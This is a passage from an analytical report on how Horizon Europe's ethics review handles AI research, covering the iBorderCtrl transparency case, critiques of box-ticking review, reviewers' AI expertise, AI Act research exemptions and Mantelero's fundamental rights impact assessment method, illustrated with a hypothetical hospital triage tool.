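Breyer appealed and lost again on 7 September 2023, but De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, describes two errors that the Court of Justice found in the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had relied partly on the right of EU institutions and member states to request information about a project's results. They must keep that information confidential, so their right to it does not give the public access. The General Court had also noted that the participants were obliged to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice replied that this obligation creates no presumption that they comply, and cannot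 justify refusing access to documents that would let someone check. Neither error changed the outcome, because the General Court had added both arguments only for completeness.

The second point also applies to ethics requirements. If the hospitals' contract requires them to test their software for bias, this proves only that they were told to.

After the first ruling, the REA released many documents with considerable redactions. *iBorderCtrl*, an openly partisan account by the claimant, Patrick Breyer, lists what remained secret, including the project's handling of profiling and stigmatisation, its safeguards against false positives, and its arrangements for complying with ethical principles.

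Breyer also reports that the EU's home affairs commissioner, answering his parliamentary questions, admitted that the project never evaluated the software's error rate or whether it was higher for certain groups. If so, a lie detector went through the ethics review and the whole project without the test most people would want first. The published files do not show whether the experts asked for one and were ignored, or never asked.

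Breyer obtained the complete version of one redacted document by his own efforts and put it online before the court had ruled. The judges ordered him to pay the costs this had unreasonably caused the REA. According to Breyer, the redacted parts of the project's communications plan showed an intention to lobby for legal reforms allowing the technology at borders. The Commission had publicly described iBorderCtrl as research that was not meant to lead to a working system. The ethics experts would have had good reason to ask about the plan, though it does not prove that their review failed.

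### The case for confidentiality

The REA has reasonable grounds for withholding files. Companies might stay away from EU projects if competitors could read their unfinished work. Applicants might write less frankly about ethical risks if they expected journalists to read the self-assessment, and ethics experts might hesitate to take on a controversial project if they expected the press to name them. The agency is also bound by law. The Horizon 2020 rules required it to protect documents that participants had submitted as confidential, and Article 19 protects the content of individual ethics cases in Horizon Europe.

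An independent inspection can find such secrecy justified. The European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints body, lists in *Search inquiries* a decision of 9 November 2026 on a Horizon Europe grant agreement held by another agency, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency. The Ombudsman's team read the full agreement and found the redactions of commercial and personal information reasonable. It objected only to the removal of codes that identify the beneficiaries, which anyone can look up elsewhere.

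But that agency had at first refused to release any of the agreement, and gave wide partial access only after the applicant asked for a review. In September 2025 the Commission likewise refused to release any of ten documents about a university's expenses in a cancer project. It released most of the material in May 2026, after the Ombudsman had stepped in. The REA also gave way on the ROBORDER methodology, and the General Court found that it had withheld too much about iBorderCtrl. Four cases are not a representative sample, but in each of them the first refusal was broader than it needed to be. An applicant who gave up at that point would have overestimated how much the law keeps secret. Two complaints about the REA's refusals to release documents on border projects, both listed by the Ombudsman on 26 January 2026, still seem to be open.

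The arguments for confidentiality concern individual projects and people, so they do not apply to totals. If someone has recorded the figures, the REA could publish how many ethics checks took place and how many projects had to change their plans. This would not expose any company's technology.

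## Whether the review is a box-ticking exercise

People who call an ethics review "box-ticking" can mean at least three things. One is that applicants fill in forms instead of thinking. Another is that reviewers check how a team treats its research participants and their data but ignore how the finished system will affect everyone else. A third is that reviewers know too little about AI to judge applicants' answers. Each complaint needs separate evidence, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

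### Forms in place of thought

Grohmann (2025) describes long-standing scepticism about compulsory ethics review in the social sciences and humanities, where rules modelled on biomedicine can be a poor fit for research on complex social and political questions. An anthropologist studying a street protest, for example, can hardly collect signed consent forms from the crowd. But this criticism concerns mandatory ethics compliance in general, and it doesn't show that Horizon Europe's procedure has the same fault.

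Applicants fill in the issues table by ticking boxes, but a yes to the AI question leads to further questions that require an explanation, such as how a doctor will keep meaningful control over the ranking. A hospital team that has never discussed this must either do so or make up an answer.

Bluffing has become much easier since 2021, because an ordinary chatbot could write 5,000 fluent characters on human oversight before anyone on the team had thought about it. The two screening experts would struggle to tell that text from the work of a team that had, so a well-written self-assessment is now weaker evidence that the applicants have thought about ethics. Generative AI might also improve applications. Grohmann proposes using it to help researchers who lack ethics support, and presents a system called EthicAlly as an illustration. Such a tool might alert the hospitals' programmers to a problem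 they had missed.

The main argument that the review is more than box-ticking is that it can be enforced. Critics have called AI ethics guidelines "toothless" and a form of "ethics washing" that lets organisations look responsible without committing to anything. Resseguier (2024), in *Research Ethics Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that research ethics review can provide the missing enforcement. Under Horizon Europe, a project that doesn't fulfil its ethics requirements can lose its funding. Resseguier had co-written an article in 2020 calling for this kind of enforcement.

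The funders have real power, but they seldom go as far as refusing a project. *Automation on the Move* (Chiusi, 2024) reports that AlgorithmWatch's inquiries about border research found one rejection on ethical grounds in Horizon 2020 and none in Horizon Europe by the end of 2023. The threat of refusal can work without being carried out. The larger limitation is that funders can enforce only what they can check. They can check whether the hospitals' bias report arrived on time, but not whether anyone on the team took it seriously.

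Resseguier does not think compliance is enough either, and wants ethics review to include "an open process of reflection and attention" in which researchers question existing norms as well as obey them. Applicants could submit a statement on their project's societal impact, or a team could talk to an expert on its system's ethical and social effects several times during development.

Enforcement and reflection may hinder each other, however. If the hospitals admit that they don't know whether busy doctors will simply follow the software's list, they give the panel a reason to attach a condition that they might have avoided by writing a confident paragraph about human control. Regular conversations with an expert would help, but a nervous team might be more open with an ethics mentor than with an ethics advisor, because the advisor reports to the Commission and the mentor usually doesn't.

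### Effects after the project ends

Research on maritime surveillance shows why the scope of a review matters. *An Ethical Framework for Maritime Surveillance Technology Projects* (Sarlio-Siintola, Tammilehto and Siintola, 2019) distinguishes the ethical problems of developing and piloting a technology from those of the final product. Its framework identifies ethical, legal and societal issues, then turns them into concrete requirements. The paper discusses two Horizon 2020 projects, MARISA and RANGER. MARISA received about €8 million from the EU and built a toolkit that combines data from many sources, including social networks (AlgorithmWatch, *MARISA*).

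*Societally Acceptable and Ethically Sustainable Way of Performing Maritime Surveillance* (Sarlio-Siintola and Tammilehto, 2019) examines RANGER's research, its technology and possible uses, and how authorities would buy and adopt it. The paper found the biggest ethical and societal challenges in the technology's use for border control. Reviewers who only asked how the team handled its test data would have missed these. But the analysis was part of the project's work, so a team could examine later use under Horizon 2020 if it wanted to or was required to.

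Horizon Europe's written rules call for a broad review. The AI checklist includes a question about negative social effects, and the European Commission says in its self-assessment guide that the impact on "the individual, society and environment must be carefully evaluated". If reviewers neglect later effects, they are not following their instructions.

The best evidence that some reviewers neglect them comes from irecs, a €3.8 million Horizon Europe project that studied how ethics reviewers cope with new technologies and ran from 2022 to 2025. irecs' *Reviewing the Ethics of AI in health and healthcare* (2024) reports that medical ethics committees focus mainly on consent and privacy when training datasets are built, and are often not involved after that. They rarely consider how AI affects health professionals, for instance by making them trust it too much. The hospitals' ranking tool carries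 that risk, and a committee could approve every consent form without noticing it.

This finding concerns local and national committees, and the Commission's panels may do better. But the two groups appear to overlap. *Proposals for adaptation of ethics review processes* (Aliukonis, Gefenas and Lukaševičienė, 2024) reports on an online survey that irecs ran from February to April 2024. Among the European respondents, 58% sat on research ethics committees, 40% were EU ethics experts and 27% were external reviewers. These figures add up to 125%, so a good number of respondents have more than one role and could bring habits from one to the other.

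The EU's review also catches projects that local committees miss. As irecs explains, some medical AI research gets no ethics committee review because countries define medical research differently, and because companies often have no committee. A company that applies to Horizon Europe has to complete the same ethics issues table as a hospital.

A single review before a project starts would still be a poor way to judge software that changes during development. irecs recommends that committees review an AI system at regular intervals, and more often where the foreseeable risk is higher. Horizon Europe could do this through its ethics checks and external advisors, but it doesn't require them for most projects.

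### How much the reviewers know about AI

irecs puts reviewers' trouble with the technical side of AI first among the problems in its policy brief. The hospitals might state, for example, that their software is explainable because it displays the three factors that contributed most to each patient's score. A reviewer with no technical background could accept this as a safeguard. A specialist would ask how the software picks the three factors, since such explanations are often approximations, calculated afterwards, that can misrepresent how a model reached its result.

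Aliukonis and colleagues also list a lack of technical knowledge among the general challenges, yet they count committees' "substantial expertise" among the strengths. Both can be true if the expertise is mostly in other fields. The most common backgrounds among the European respondents were biomedicine and health science (32%), social sciences (22%) and life science (17%). 66% of the respondents took part in assessing projects on AI in health. If each person named one main background, at least 37% both came from one of those three fields and assessed health AI.

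That isn't a serious flaw, because a doctor can judge better than a programmer how a three-month delay affects a patient. But the survey can't show how well these people judge AI, because respondents rated their own competence. Aliukonis and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that people interested in new technologies may have been more likely to answer. A better test would give panels a proposal with known technical flaws and count how many they spot.

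Horizon Europe's division of labour is a partial defence, because ethics experts can rely on the scientific evaluators' view of whether the software is robust. Where that view is missing, as it may now be for MSCA postdoctoral fellowships, the ethics experts' ignorance of AI does more damage. Only two people carry out the screening, so for the hospitals' proposal they would together have to cover health records, research on patients, a non-EU partner and machine learning.

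irecs suggests setting up AI subcommittees within existing ethics committees, or separate "digital ethics committees" that combine AI experts with social scientists and other researchers. The project also set out to train at least 600 people, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A course can teach a lawyer to ask where the training data came from, but it is less likely to teach the lawyer whether the answer is any good. The Commission could instead put an AI specialist on every screening that involves AI. The trouble is that the form's question covers any use of AI, which may soon describe most proposals, and there may not be enough specialists willing to read them.

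### What the AI Act leaves to ethics review

The ethics review remains important under the EU's AI Act because the Act leaves out much of research. Article 2(6) exempts AI "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development, as the Polytechnic University of Turin notes in its account of a panel with Alessandro Mantelero, a professor there. Article 2(8) more broadly exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before the system reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

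The hospitals can't rely on Article 2(6), because they want to use their software to treat patients. Article 2(8) exempts them while they train the software on old records and compare its rankings with doctors' past decisions. That exemption ends once doctors test it on a real waiting list, even if the grant has two years left.

Researchers may misjudge whether the EU AI Act's research exemptions cover their work. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that the Act's obligations could apply in many more cases than the AI community realises. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers outside the exemptions must meet all applicable obligations, with fines of up to €35 million. That maximum is for prohibited practices, and a research team would face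 a lower maximum for errors in its documentation.

Part of the Act does not yet apply, even after the research phase. Article 27 requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a structured estimate of how a high-risk AI system could harm each right in the EU Charter, before they use the system. The Act as adopted set this duty to begin in August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. Public hospitals could be affected if their tool counts as a high-risk use.

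Data protection and medical research law still apply in the meantime, but neither is designed to examine an AI system as a whole. *From principles to practice*, the description of a panel at the privacy and data protection conference CPDP, therefore calls ethics review "the main way to provide safeguards for human-centred AI" in research. It also suggests that traditional ethics structures may need to be revamped. At a science forum in Katowice, reported by Turin, Mantelero similarly argued that the Commission and EU research bodies should add their own protection for ethical principles and fundamental rights, including for research AI that the Act does not regulate.

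A defender of the exemption could object that legislators left research out on purpose, and that the Commission should not bring the burden back through the ethics forms. This objection has some force for a small laboratory that will never release its software, but less for the hospitals, which are asking for public money to build something for public use. Researchers who don't want the extra scrutiny can also look for other funding.

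### A rating for each right

The Commission's research ethics team asked Mantelero to work out what such protection would look like. In the resulting note, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, published in May 2026, Mantelero (2026) writes that the traditional EU ethics review "does not specifically focus on fundamental rights". Article 19 has always required projects to respect the Charter, but reviewers had no method for going through the rights it contains.

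The hospitals may think they already have one, since EU data protection law requires an impact assessment when the processing of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In theory, this assessment should cover other rights too. According to Rijo, Mantelero found that in practice those rights get little attention and assessors use data protection categories to justify their conclusions. A team thinking in those terms might answer a question about whether the ranking treats older patients fairly by explaining how it protects their data.

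In a FRIA, the team takes each right that the system could affect and rates the risk as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on four things:

- how likely the harm is;
- how many people it could reach;
- how serious it would be;
- how much effort it would take to undo.

The ranking tool would probably pose a high risk to the right to non-discrimination. The software is likely to repeat any bias in the old records, and that bias would affect every patient in the disadvantaged group. The hospitals could move a patient back up the list in seconds, but they might not be able to reverse an illness that had worsened during the wait. The risk to data protection might be low if the records never left the hospitals' servers.

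Mantelero's method sensibly does not turn these levels into numbers or average them across rights. An average of "very high" for discrimination and "low" for data protection would fall in the middle, and a reviewer who saw only the average would miss the "very high" result, which matters most. The drawback is that two teams can mean different things by "high", and there is no score to check them against.

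At the Katowice forum, Mantelero also argued that no competing interest can override fundamental rights in a FRIA. Under this principle, the hospitals could not justify discrimination against one group by pointing to shorter waits for everyone else. Taken literally, the principle goes further than the Charter, which allows the law to limit many rights where this is necessary and proportionate. But as a rule for developers, it has the advantage of making them fix a problem before arguing that the benefits justify it.

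The practical half of the note has one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers. Researchers plan the assessment, set its scope and identify the risks, then analyse and manage those risks. One annex gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the Charter. AI for personalised medicine can threaten the right to health if it under-represents some groups, and a companion robot in a school can affect children's freedom of thought through the values it suggests. A second annex applies the method to a case study step by step, which should help applicants who have never read the Charter.

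### What the note leaves open

Mantelero's method directly addresses the complaint about scope. It requires a team to consider each right separately and to look at how people may use the system in different situations. A team that has to consider each right will find it hard to stop at consent and privacy.

It does less to stop forms from replacing thought, because the researcher's questionnaire is another form. The ratings do at least require reasons, though a chatbot can produce those too. A reviewer can also challenge a "low" rating more easily than a vague promise to respect fundamental rights.

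The note may require more expertise from reviewers. Its checklist gives them specific questions to ask, which should help someone new to AI. But Mantelero has said that a FRIA requires knowledge of both fundamental rights and the project's scientific field. A screening pair that already had to cover medicine and machine learning would now need to know the Charter as well.

The note is no more binding than the Ethics by Design guidance and carries the same disclaimer. Its effect depends largely on the reviewers. Rijo reports that, under their checklist, they are to ask for a FRIA if a proposal lacks one. If an ethics assessment panel makes that request a condition of clearance, the hospitals have to comply. The two experts at the screening stage cannot set such a condition, so a project they consider ordinary could go ahead without a FRIA.

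The note was also somewhat out of date when it appeared. According to Rijo, a footnote lists January to May 2024 as the period when the note's web sources were consulted, and the text does not mention the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. An applicant who relied on the note for the Act's timetable would get the wrong dates, but the method is little affected because the Charter has not changed. Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) had already set out the elements of a model template in a law journal.

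Applicants may soon have to reconcile the note's questionnaire with an official one. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a separate questionnaire for organisations that must carry out a FRIA under Article 27. Mantelero describes the research method as aligned with the Act, but if the Commission's final questionnaire is organised differently, the hospitals may have to repeat parts of the work before they put their tool into routine use.

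According to the note's disclaimer, it is "quite plausible" that reviewers will assess proposals on very similar topics, or with similar techniques, differently. Some differences are justified. For example, the same ranking software is more dangerous in a cancer ward than in a cosmetic surgery clinic. Others may only reflect who was on the panel. Aliukonis and colleagues suggest that ethics committees publish their criteria, membership and decisions, which would let applicants tell which differences are justified. But Article 19 keeps the content of individual Horizon Europe cases confidential, so a hospital with three requirements can't find out why a similar project had none.
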